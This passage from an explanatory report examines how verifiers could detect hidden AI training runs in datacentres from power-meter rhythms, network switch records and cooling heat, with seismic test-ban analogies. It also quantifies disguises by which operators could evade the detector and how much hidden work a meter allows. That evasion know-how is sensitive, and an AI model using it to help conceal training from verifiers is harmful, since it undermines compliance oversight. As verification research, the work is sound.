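The researchers had to write their own model of inference, and haven't compared it with measured power. It combines random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz with bursts of prefill. They deliberately made it noisy, with more total fluctuation than training in the frequency range they search. It also behaves like a single service, whereas a real facility would run many independent services whose fluctuations partly cancel. In these respects, the simulation is harder for the detector than a real facility might be. But real inference could have regular patterns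 that the model leaves out.

In a simulated violation, one large training run uses 90 percent of the facility's peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs use the rest. In the harmless case, inference replaces the large run but the small jobs stay, so the detector can't just flag any sign of training. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, and the detector classifies five minutes of readings at a time.

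### Following a cadence that drifts

If the cadence never changed, a verifier could calculate the strength of each frequency over the whole five minutes and look for a sharp peak. When the cadence drifts, the peak spreads over many frequencies and may disappear. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers developed to track sounds in sonar recordings and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves.

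The first step is to make a spectrogram. Software cuts the five minutes into 36 frames of 16 seconds, with a new frame starting every 8 seconds, and calculates the strength of each frequency in each frame. Frequencies 1/16 Hz apart can be distinguished in a 16-second frame, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

Next, the software turns the spectrogram into a contrast map:

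L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln m(j)

S(k, j) is the strength of bin k in frame j, and m(j) is the median strength of all the bins in that frame. A bin 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 3. A general rise in fluctuations lifts the median along with every bin, so it doesn't look like a cadence.

The last step is to find the best path through the map, choosing one bin in each frame. The score of the best path is

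V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where n is the number of frames and kⱼ is the bin chosen in frame j. The first sum rewards paths through strong bins. The second subtracts a penalty for moving, with λ set to 1, so each step to a neighbouring bin costs one unit of contrast. This suits a cadence that drifts gradually, and discourages a path that jumps between unrelated bursts.

Suppose the map has only three frames and three bins, with these invented contrasts:

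| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | **3.0** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | **2.8** | **2.9** |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A path that stays at 0.8750 Hz scores (3.0 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3, or 1.4. The path in bold moves up one bin after the first frame and loses one unit for the move, but scores (3.0 + 2.8 + 2.9 − 1) / 3, or about 2.6.

With 36 frames and 23 bins there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead works forward one frame at a time. For each bin it keeps only the best path that ends there, since a worse path to the same bin would still be worse after the same later steps. It finds the best overall path in about 18,500 comparisons.

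The software will find a best path even in pure noise, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it at the score that 1 percent of simulated harmless recordings exceed, which was about 0.91 in their main test. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73. They used 200 harmless recordings, two of which scored above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 or 4 percent.

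### Detection rates and the meter

The tracker detected every run when the cadence's drift (its typical distance from its usual value) was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. An approximation to the best possible test, which has access to the simulation's own average frequency patterns, detected every run at every drift, so the tracker has little room to improve when operators aren't hiding anything.

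A test that looks for one fixed peak did almost as well without drift, detecting 98 percent of runs. Its detection rate fell to 59 percent with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 percent with 0.4 Hz. Ordinary faults could easily cause a drift of 0.1 Hz, so the test could miss runs even when the operator is honest. A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3 percent of runs, because it works only if the cycle's frequency stays almost constant for the full five minutes.

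The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the tracker detected only 33 percent of runs. Two readings a second are too few to show a cadence such as 1.3 Hz directly, but it appears in the readings as a false rhythm at 0.7 Hz, which the tracker can follow. The same effect makes wheels appear to turn backwards on film. Many meters filter out such false rhythms, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

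Each reading also has to be an average over no more than half a second. Averaging over τ seconds leaves this share of a swing at frequency f:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz power swing over half a second leaves 64 percent of it, while averaging over a full second leaves none because every reading covers one whole cycle. In the simulations, the detection rate fell from 94 percent with half-second averaging to 32 percent with one-second averaging.

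These requirements are modest. Grid companies already use phasor measurement units, which Cheerla says report 30 or 60 times a second. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) finds these units highly effective for slow oscillations. A billing meter that stores one average every few minutes would be useless for this purpose.

The choice of frequencies is a bigger worry, because a search from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz would miss the basic rhythm of a run with ten-second iterations (0.1 Hz), and also the 0.2 Hz rhythm that was most common at Dominion's data centre. The tracker might still pick up a multiple of the basic frequency, since square waves contain these too, but the simulations didn't include such slow runs. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could extend the search downward with longer frames. A frame would have to last 80 seconds to hold as many cycles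 at 0.1 Hz as a 16-second frame holds at 0.5 Hz. Five minutes of readings would then give only six overlapping frames, so the verifier would probably have to record for longer before deciding.

### Operators that try to hide

Kimpson and colleagues next simulated an operator with full knowledge of the detector, its threshold and the meter. They tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. One disguise hid 88 percent of five-minute windows from the fixed-frequency tests without slowing training.

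Nearly all the disguises failed against the tracker, which detected at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of the 46 settings. Of the other three settings, one hid 24 percent of windows but made training take about 2.6 times as long, and another hid 12 percent but made it take about 4.8 times as long. The third hid 55 percent and kept the chips working at full speed. A variant of it, tested separately, hid 73 percent, also with no expected loss of speed.

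These last two disguises have a different drawback: the model learns less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small language model on one chip, with and without each disguise. The first disguise needed 267 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result, and the variant needed 93 percent more. An operator would choose the variant, which hides more and needs less extra compute, so 93 percent is the relevant figure. It fell to 81 percent when they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise.

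An 81 to 93 percent increase would lengthen a three-month run to between five and six months on the same chips. The increase is within the range of delays Gargiulo and Kulp measured for their disguises on a single chip. The estimate is uncertain, because the test model had only 30 million weights and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

A verifier can improve detection a little by adding up the evidence from all paths through the map, instead of using only the best path as the tracker does. On new simulated windows, this raised detection from 45 to 61 percent for the first disguise and from 28 to 36 percent for the variant. None of the simulated disguises used batteries or other energy storage to flatten the load before it reached the meter. Such storage might hide the cadence completely.

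### Watching for a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day at every harmless facility. A verifier that watches for longer than five minutes needs a way to combine the windows into one decision.

Kimpson and colleagues compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated harmless windows and calculated

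p = (1 + number of harmless windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

e = 1 / (2√p)

The value e measures how strongly a window points to training. If a window scores higher than all 5,000 harmless windows, e is about 35.4. If half of the harmless windows score at least as high, e is about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the values from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows with the highest possible value are enough, since 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250.

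For harmless windows, e averages 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the verifier watches. This assumes that false signals in different windows are unrelated, which might not be true in a real facility if, for example, a piece of equipment produced the same misleading rhythm for weeks. In 2,000 simulated harmless days, the method raised three false alarms.

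Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs with each of the two disguises that had hidden the most windows.

| | First disguise | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra compute needed | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would probably catch few of the remaining 13 percent, because the product did not tend to grow in 25 of these 26 runs.

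The 87 percent is also an average over cadences chosen at random. The variant worked much better at some cadences than at others. An operator that could choose its cadence would presumably pick one of those, so its chance of escaping would be higher than 13 percent.

### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a regular rhythm in the power, and other kinds of work can have one too. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with three more elaborate classifiers, which combined the tracker's score with other features or used the shape of the power curve. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then tried the classifiers on five loads that don't train a model:

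- a program that goes through every step of training but throws away each update
- a program that calculates gradients and never uses them
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves

Every classifier labelled each of these as training at least 97 percent of the time. If two loads produce the same power curve, more data or a better classifier wouldn't distinguish them, because the meter records only power.

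An operator with something to hide has no reason to imitate training, so the first program on the list is mostly a theoretical concern. Inference is a more practical concern. Some companies dedicate groups of chips to prefill, and some process large batches of stored requests. In both cases, many chips can repeat the same forward pass in step. A long queue of requests might therefore add a training-like rhythm as well as remove the daily pattern.

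Hardware can produce rhythms too. When the load on the A100 varied, the chip's power controller added a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, inside the search band. This should matter less in a large facility, because thousands of controllers act independently and their swings mostly cancel. Dominion's 0.4 Hz cycle is within the A100's range, but independent controllers seem an unlikely cause of 10 to 15 MW swings at a 100 MW site. Cheerla describes a different case in Dominion's area, where a data centre's backup power equipment caused an oscillation near 14.7 Hz for about two hours. That is well outside the tracker's band, but other equipment might oscillate within it.

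Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of frequencies at which their instruments produce false signals, and discard any candidate signal at those frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data centre. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile it, and the verifier would also ignore signals from real training at the listed frequencies.

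## Network traffic and heat

A power meter can show that thousands of chips pause together, but not why. Network equipment can record the exchange of gradients that causes the pause, including which chips took part and how much data they sent. Heat reveals much less about what the chips are doing, but a verifier can sometimes observe it from outside the site.

### Internal and external networks

A data centre's internal network, which connects its chips to each other, is much faster than the link between the site and the outside world. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 chips. Each chip has its own link to chips in other servers, which carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes (GB), per second. Files travel over a second internal network, so saving a copy of the weights doesn't hold up the training.

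Traffic to customers is small by comparison. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that an AI service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends out. In their extreme case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The whole site then sends out about 80 GB per second, which the internal links of two SAKURAONE chips could carry.

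### How chips communicate in training

Engineers divide a large training run across chips in three main ways. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different examples and then average their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work within each layer and combine their partial results straight away.

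A common way to average gradients is to arrange the copies in a ring. With d copies, each one cuts its gradient into d pieces. The copies pass pieces around the ring d − 1 times to add them up, and another d − 1 times to hand out the totals. Each copy therefore sends

traffic per iteration = N × b × 2(d − 1)/d

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes per value. Konishi and colleagues planned their cluster for jobs such as training a model with 70 billion weights on 256 chips. Suppose the chips hold 16 copies of that model and use two bytes per value. Each copy then sends about 262 GB per iteration, or 16 GB per chip, which takes a third of a second at full speed.

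*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a company's training runs on 384 to 1,664 chips. Communication took up to 20 percent of each iteration for one model and up to 55 percent for another. In the researchers' own tests on language models, traffic from a single chip switched on and off in a regular pattern. They could calculate how much data would be sent, and between which chips, before the run started, using the model's design and how they had divided it among the chips.

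The traffic also comes in intense bursts. *ForestColl* (2024) cites reports from Meta, Alibaba and Amazon of bursts that can fill a link completely. In *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024), Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on a small test network. The peak rate was more than 60 times the average, even when measured over 5-millisecond intervals. In *HyGra* (2026), a paper on simulating such networks, traffic between servers holds steady while all the chips are busy and drops to zero as the batch finishes. A verifier that stored only one average per minute would miss these changes, just as a slow power meter does.

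### Why inference can be just as busy

Chips also have to communicate during inference if the model is spread over several of them. *PRESERVE* (2025) describes how the chips combine partial results at every layer, with traffic growing in proportion to the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that traffic within a server is useful for separating training from inference. They expect a clearer difference in the traffic between groups of chips, because separate groups running a finished model need to exchange nothing more than tokens.

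This difference is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the example of a model with 256 experts that uses eight per token. A batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert only 256 tokens on average. To give each expert more tokens, operators combine requests from many chips into one large batch. At every layer with experts, the chips send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. With 64 chips (eight of SAKURAONE's servers) and a batch of 4,096, this exchange takes more than 100 microseconds.

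Reusing saved results also adds network traffic. Some services save the intermediate results of processing a long document so that the chips don't have to process it again for the next question. *CALVO* (2026) describes services that keep these results in memory spread across many servers. Fetching them can take longer than the computing that follows, and *CALVO* predicts that this kind of inference will become mainstream.

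Heavy traffic between servers is weak evidence of training. The size of each data exchange may be better evidence. The size of a gradient exchange depends on the number of weights, so it is the same in every iteration, while inference traffic varies with the number of tokens.

Traffic in mixture-of-experts models may also help distinguish training from inference. Li and colleagues found that during training, each layer with experts has four exchanges per batch, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The backward exchanges repeat the forward pattern because the gradients have to return to the experts that handled the same tokens. Inference has no backward pass, so it should have only the first two exchanges. A search of recent preprints found no test of whether these or any other traffic patterns can separate training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead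 Telemetry* did test this with chip readings.

### Reconstructing training from switch records

The closest experiment comes from a company that rents out chips for training. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) wanted to diagnose slowdowns in customers' training runs without asking the customers how the runs were set up. They used records from the network switches, which list each transfer's start time, duration and size, and the chips that sent and received it, but not the data itself.

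The software first groups all the chips that communicate with each other. Traffic that stays within a server doesn't pass through the switches, so the software also merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. It then uses the gaps between transfers to detect new iterations. Gaps are shorter within an iteration than between iterations, so a sudden change marks the start of a new one.

Next, the software labels the traffic between each pair of chips as pipeline traffic if the transfers in an iteration are usually all the same size, or as gradient exchange if the sizes vary. It corrects some mistakes using the rule that if chip A averages gradients with B, and B does so with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. Each iteration ends when the gradient exchange finishes.

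From one minute of records, the software found 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips, and the researchers confirmed them with the people running the jobs. In five other jobs, each with 1,024 chips, it labelled every communicating pair correctly. Without the correction rule, it got 96 percent right. On another job with 1,024 chips, its timeline of the training differed from the job's own logs by less than 0.3 percent.

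These results show that switch records can reveal the iteration cadence much more directly than a power meter can. But the software treats every job as training. Jiang and colleagues didn't try it on inference, and it would probably group the chips of a large mixture-of-experts service too. It might also label some of their traffic as gradient exchange, because the transfers vary in size. A verifier would need a further test to tell training from inference, and would need to know that the operator hadn't altered the records.

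### What taps inside the cluster would reveal

A network tap copies the data passing through a connection. Baker and colleagues consider two places to put one. A tap on a chip's links to its memory or to neighbouring chips would capture the most data, but these links carry terabytes per second and are very hard to modify. Links between servers carry about 100 GB per second and are easier to tap. Recording all of this traffic would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to store random samples or process the data immediately.

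The samples would include the chips' inputs and outputs, and the small programs, called kernels, that tell the chips what to calculate. A verifier could re-run some kernels on chips that both sides trust, to check that the kernels do what the operator claims. It would then have to show that the kernels and data came only from the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Encryption is another obstacle, because the operator would have to make the keys available on chips it oversees or leave some of the chips' security features switched off.

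Baker and colleagues worry that taps between servers may capture too little traffic. This would seriously limit checks of exactly which code ran, but it may matter less for recognising training. Tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of the traffic in Li and colleagues' tests, and Jiang and colleagues say engineers usually keep it within a server. But inference also uses tensor parallelism, and the gradient exchange in a large training run has to cross between servers, where taps are easier to install. A verifier that only needed to recognise this exchange could store the sizes and times of transfers instead of the data, which would take much less space and should still work with encrypted data.

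O'Gara and colleagues propose three indicators of large-scale training: the number of chips, steady use close to their peak rate, and communication patterns within servers that reflect how engineers have divided the model. They suggest measuring these at the chips or at network switches, but don't report a test. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about traffic within servers apply to the third indicator. They also think counting chips is unlikely to work against a state, which could split one large job into several that look harmless.

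Scher and Thiergart suggest using the network to restrict training as well as to recognise it. Only training sends gradients back through the layers. An operator could declare which chips hold the early layers and which hold the later ones, and network equipment could then block backward traffic. The equipment would still have to let each finished token return to the early layers, but a token is only a few bytes. This would probably require custom equipment, and they don't know how easily an operator could get around it.

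### The link to the outside

A verifier that can watch only a training cluster's external link will not see the gradients, because chips exchange them over the internal network (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The cluster's outside traffic consists of occasional transfers, such as downloading data or uploading a copy of the weights. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weak signal that an operator could remove entirely by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

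Inference for customers is easier to see from outside, because prompts arrive and answers leave all day. A verifier could check whether a site's traffic roughly fits the number of customers it claims to serve. Low traffic wouldn't show that the site was training, since it might be running simulations or using a model to process its own documents, and a site with high traffic could still be training on some of its chips.

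Cryptocurrency mining can also be detected from outside. Most miners join a pool, which shares out the work and the rewards. The pool's server keeps sending each miner new puzzles, and the miner keeps sending back near-solutions to prove that it is working. Network administrators can look for connections to known pools or for the standard format of these messages. If the messages are encrypted, their small size and regular timing may still identify them. This method relies on the miner's need for constant contact with the pool, whereas a training run can go for weeks without outside contact. Even if a site is found to be mining, other chips there may be doing something else.

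### What heat and cooling equipment show

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. An infrared image can show whether the cooling equipment is warm, and so whether the site is running. With access to the cooling water, a verifier could calculate the load:

heat = water flow × 4.2 × temperature rise

The result is in kilowatts when the flow is in kilograms per second and the temperature rise is in degrees Celsius. A flow of 240 kg per second that warms by 10 degrees carries away about 10 megawatts (MW). This estimate could serve as a rough check on a power meter, but it doesn't show what the chips were calculating.

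Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a site can be before its cooling equipment stops standing out.

| Power | Approximate number of H100 chips | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

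A 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks odd. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer for detecting data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though four is too few to say exactly where the method stops working.

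Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a steady load of 10 MW is not enough to identify an AI site. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably too low. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants can also draw steady loads of this size. An operator that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

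### Why heat can't show the training cycle

Water, metal and air take time to warm up and cool down, so temperature follows power slowly. In a simple model,

C × dT/dt = P − T/R

where P is the heat from the chips, T is how far the cooling water is above its temperature with the chips off, C is the energy needed to warm the system by one degree, and R is the eventual temperature rise per megawatt. The time constant, τ = R × C, is roughly how long the system takes to respond to a change. If power rises and falls smoothly f times a second, the share of the swing that survives in the temperature is

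1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

Suppose a 10 MW site has 100 tonnes of cooling water, which warms by 10 degrees at full load. Then C is 420 megajoules per degree, R is 1 degree per megawatt, and τ is 420 seconds, or seven minutes. The table shows what happens to the 3 MW swing of 10,000 chips training in step.

| Length of cycle | Share that survives | Temperature swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.04% | 0.001 °C |
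| 10 seconds | 0.4% | 0.01 °C |
| 10 minutes | 22% | 0.7 °C |
| 1 hour | 81% | 2.4 °C |
| 1 day | Nearly 100% | 3.0 °C |

The size of the water system is invented, but even with a tenth as much water, its temperature would vary by only about a hundredth of a degree in a one-second cycle. Weather and pumps and fans switching on and off would easily hide that. A satellite would also be limited by taking only occasional images.

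Temperature still reflects slower changes. It could show when a long job starts or stops, or whether the load follows customers' daily habits, though a steady load doesn't necessarily mean training.

Koopmanschap and Barten also discuss using seismic sensors, which could pick up vibrations from the compressors and fans in a site's cooling system. This might help confirm a suspected underground site, but the sensors have to be nearby, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. If the fans' speed follows the water temperature, their vibrations won't reveal the training cycle either.

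## What physics fixes and what an operator can change

Someone who tests a nuclear weapon underground can choose the place, depth and rock, but can't change how an explosion pushes on its surroundings. AI developers have more freedom, because the rhythm that makes large training runs easy to recognise comes mostly from how engineers organise the work, which they could change.

### What a tester can choose

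A bomb cannot radiate waves like those from slip on a fault, because it would have to pull the rock inward along one direction as hard as it pushed outward along another, and gas pressure can only push.

A blast made of many charges can look more like an earthquake because it is spread out in space and time, as an earthquake is, while a nuclear device releases its energy at one point almost instantly. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, nearly all American industrial explosions of 100 tons or more in the 1980s were series of over a hundred small charges, placed metres apart and fired with short delays.

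A tester can bury an explosion only as deep as a drill can reach, so they cannot imitate an earthquake at 50 km. Routine weapons tests of up to 150 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) seem to have been less than 1 km deep. Rock type makes a modest difference, since explosions in weak, porous rock have somewhat lower P/S ratios.

A tester who wants to hide an explosion among earthquakes also needs a site where earthquakes occur. Large parts of the Soviet Union had no significant earthquakes. Two-thirds of Soviet earthquakes above mb 3.5 were off the Kuril-Kamchatka coast, and *Identifying Seismic Events* notes that almost all of these were either deep beneath land or shallow beneath the ocean. No one can bury a bomb as deep as the earthquakes beneath land, and underwater sound sensors would detect a test at sea.

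### Explosions in cavities

Decoupling, which the United States accused China of using, works by lowering the pressure on the rock. When a bomb goes off in solid rock, the gas crushes the surrounding rock and drives a strong wave outward. In a large cavity, the gas expands before it reaches the wall, so it puts much less pressure on the rock. The rock mostly flexes and springs back instead of breaking, and less of the bomb's energy leaves as seismic waves.

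*Identifying Seismic Events* warns that a decoupled explosion of 1 to 10 kilotons could produce signals like those of a chemical explosion of 10 to 100 tons, or an earthquake of magnitude 2 to 3. That hundredfold reduction is larger than the strongest on record, the factor of 70 that Liang cites. With a reduction by a factor of 40, the most that Liang's source expects outside salt, the usual formula for hard rock gives a 1-kiloton explosion an mb of 3.25 instead of 4.45. About 2,900 earthquakes a year reach mb 4.45 and about 35,000 reach mb 3.25, so analysts would have twelve times as many to rule out.

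In a decoupled explosion, the cavity wall still moves outward on all sides, so the ratio of P to S waves should still indicate an explosion rather than an earthquake if a station can measure both well enough. But decoupling may weaken the signal too much for that, leaving an event that nobody can identify, like the one at Lop Nor in 2020.

A decoupled test can also be mistaken for a chemical explosion. In the 1980s, about 20 American mines each set off blasts of around 200 tons, perhaps tens of times a year.

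### Stress in the surrounding rock

Underground rock is often under stress before an explosion, because movements of the Earth's crust squeeze it harder in one direction than in another. Intact rock can bear this stress, but an explosion leaves a cavity surrounded by broken rock, which can bear less of it. The rock farther out then shifts, and nearby faults may slip. This process, called tectonic release, adds something like a small earthquake to the explosion, at almost the same place and time.

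The moment tensor shows how this blurs the picture. Take an ideal explosion, with diagonal numbers 1, 1 and 1, and add fault slip of strength s, with numbers s, 0 and −s. The combined source is

1 + s, 1, 1 − s

The average, v, is still 1, because slip doesn't change the volume. The largest difference from the average, r, is s. The share of volume change is therefore

k = v / (|v| + r) = 1 / (1 + s)

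Without slip, k is 1. If the slip is as strong as the explosion, k is 0.5, and if it is three times as strong, k is 0.25. Tectonic release can therefore make an explosion look much more like an earthquake, but in this simple model it can't bring k down to zero, the value for pure slip. A measured k of 0.25 could still be inconclusive, because a small, shallow event may not produce recordings good enough to tell 0.25 from zero.

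A tester has limited control over tectonic release. Choosing a site where the rock is under less stress might reduce it, but the amount depends on local conditions that are hard to know in advance.

### What training requires and what engineers choose

Training changes a model's weights by definition. Other ways of finding better weights exist, but developers train large models with gradients, so in practice training also needs backward passes. Backward passes need memory for the gradients and for intermediate results from the forward pass.

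Much of the rest is engineering convention. Chips usually finish an iteration together because this keeps every copy of the weights the same. They could update at different times, but some gradients would then come from slightly outdated weights, which can make learning less efficient. How often iterations repeat depends on model size, batch size, hardware and how engineers divide the work among the chips.

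In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues deliberately leave out training that abandons synchronous iterations, but they simulated one loosely timed run, whose cadence varied widely and whose iterations slipped. Their three classifiers detected it in 47 to 100 percent of recordings. That run still had iterations, so the result is weak evidence of whether the classifiers would detect a run with no common cycle.

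Batch size is also a choice, but one with a statistical limit. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, and beyond some point the extra accuracy is worth little. Kimpson and colleagues use a 2018 model by McCandlish and others in which the progress from one update is proportional to

B / (B + N)

where B is the batch size and N, the gradient noise scale, measures how much gradients vary between examples. In their small language model, N was about 14 of the units in which they counted batches, and a normal batch was 8. The progress from one update is then 8/22, or 0.36. With a batch of 64 it is 64/78, or 0.82. An operator would get 2.3 times the progress from eight times as many examples, and so would need about 3.5 times as many examples to learn the same amount.

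The number of extra examples needed depends heavily on N. If N were 128, training with the larger batch would take only about 41 percent more examples. The same model predicts that the less efficient of their two best disguises would need between 53 and 184 percent more examples, with the lower figure for the highest N. The overhead measured on a small AI model may therefore be a poor guide to the overhead for a large one.

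### The energy needed for each token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use can reveal training in a way the operator can't avoid. In the forward pass, the chip does about two operations for each weight and token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because at each layer the chip has to calculate how the loss depends on the weights and on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to do the same calculations for the layer before. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight and token, three times as many as inference, which needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training also needs about three times the energy for the same number of tokens. An operator could move this energy use around or train less, but couldn't remove the difference without giving up the weight updates.

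The weakness is that a meter measures energy, not tokens or model size. In this invented example, every operation takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and every job draws 420 watts.

| Job | Operations per token | Energy per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 7 billion weights | 14 billion | 0.021 J | 20,000 |
| Training, 7 billion weights | 42 billion | 0.063 J | 6,700 |
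| Inference, 21 billion weights | 42 billion | 0.063 J | 6,700 |

A meter that records only energy cannot distinguish the three jobs. A verifier who could trust the operator's figures for tokens and model size would notice the difference, but then most of the evidence would come from those figures.

The factor of three isn't constant either. LoRA leaves most weights unchanged, so the chip can skip most of their gradient calculations, and the ratio falls to about two. During decode, the chip uses a lot of energy fetching weights for each token, so inference can use more energy per token than you would predict from its operation count. Reinforcement learning adds a lot of ordinary inference to training.

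The energy of a single operation varies even more. Kimpson and colleagues, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 60 combinations of number format, data and memory placement on an A100 chip. Energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25 across them. Changing the number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data nearly doubled it. Variation this large can easily hide a threefold difference between training and inference.

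Still, energy limits how much training an operator can do. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the A100 used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so a run of that size would need 31 to 61 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A 10 MW site would take roughly four to eight months to supply that much energy. More efficient chips reduce the energy needed but don't eliminate it.

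### How much hidden work a power reading allows

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the worst-case figure mentioned earlier, hidden work equal to 116 percent of a chip's capacity. They assume that the verifier can trust the meter and has some other way to confirm that the operator ran the declared work in the declared number format.

Let D be the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. The chip uses

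E = rD + qH + E₀

where r is the energy of one declared operation, q is the energy of one hidden operation, and E₀ is overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. The verifier knows E and D, but knows r and E₀ only within a range. An honest operator might have used as much as r_max × D + E₀,max, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that amount. If the declared work and the overhead really used the least energy possible, the operator can spend the rest on hidden work:

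H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / q

The hidden work also has to fit in the time that remains. If declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast, then

H ≤ γ × (1 − h) × capacity

The smaller of these two limits applies. The A100 figures are as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy of a declared operation, 16-bit | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
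| Lowest energy of a hidden operation, 8-bit | 0.51 picojoules |
| Width of the range for overhead | 41.2 watts |
| Capacity, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Capacity, 8-bit | 624 trillion operations per second |

Suppose declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. At 2.19 picojoules per operation, it could plausibly need 287 watts, but at 1.10 picojoules it might need only 144. The difference is 143 watts, and the uncertain overhead adds 41, for a total of 184 watts. That is enough power for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 picojoules each, or 116 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The time limit allows about the same amount, because the remaining 58 percent of the time is enough for 0.58 × 624 trillion, or 362 trillion operations per second.

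This is the worst case. At 10 percent declared use, energy limits hidden work to 47 percent of capacity. At 80 percent, there is enough spare energy for 197 percent but only enough time for 40 percent. If the declared work keeps the chip fully busy, no time remains for hidden work.

The 116 percent figure is deliberately cautious. It assumes that every energy figure can take its most favourable value for the operator at the same time, and the 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the limit falls to 66 percent. Using the speeds the researchers reached on the A100, instead of the published maximums, lowers the original 116 percent to 91 percent.

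Kimpson and colleagues also ran an experiment to see how much work they could hide. They compared honest ten-second runs with runs that did the same declared work plus hidden work, and matched the total energy. The hidden work reached 41 percent of capacity before the meter would have raised an alarm. The experiment shows a gap in what the meter can measure, but the hidden work was simple 8-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't show that anyone could fit useful training into that gap.

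Further information lowers the limit considerably.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| It can also re-run the work and observe the operator's clock speed and memory use | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured language-model blocks | 7.1% |
| The chip was never in its cold, idle state | 5.9% |

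Each row keeps the conditions of the rows before it. The second row presents the biggest practical difficulty, because no method for observing the chip's clock speed is ready for use. If the verifier can't observe the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit near 100 percent. The 34 percent also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. If the difference were larger, as it might be between chips from different makers, the limit would be about 54 percent.

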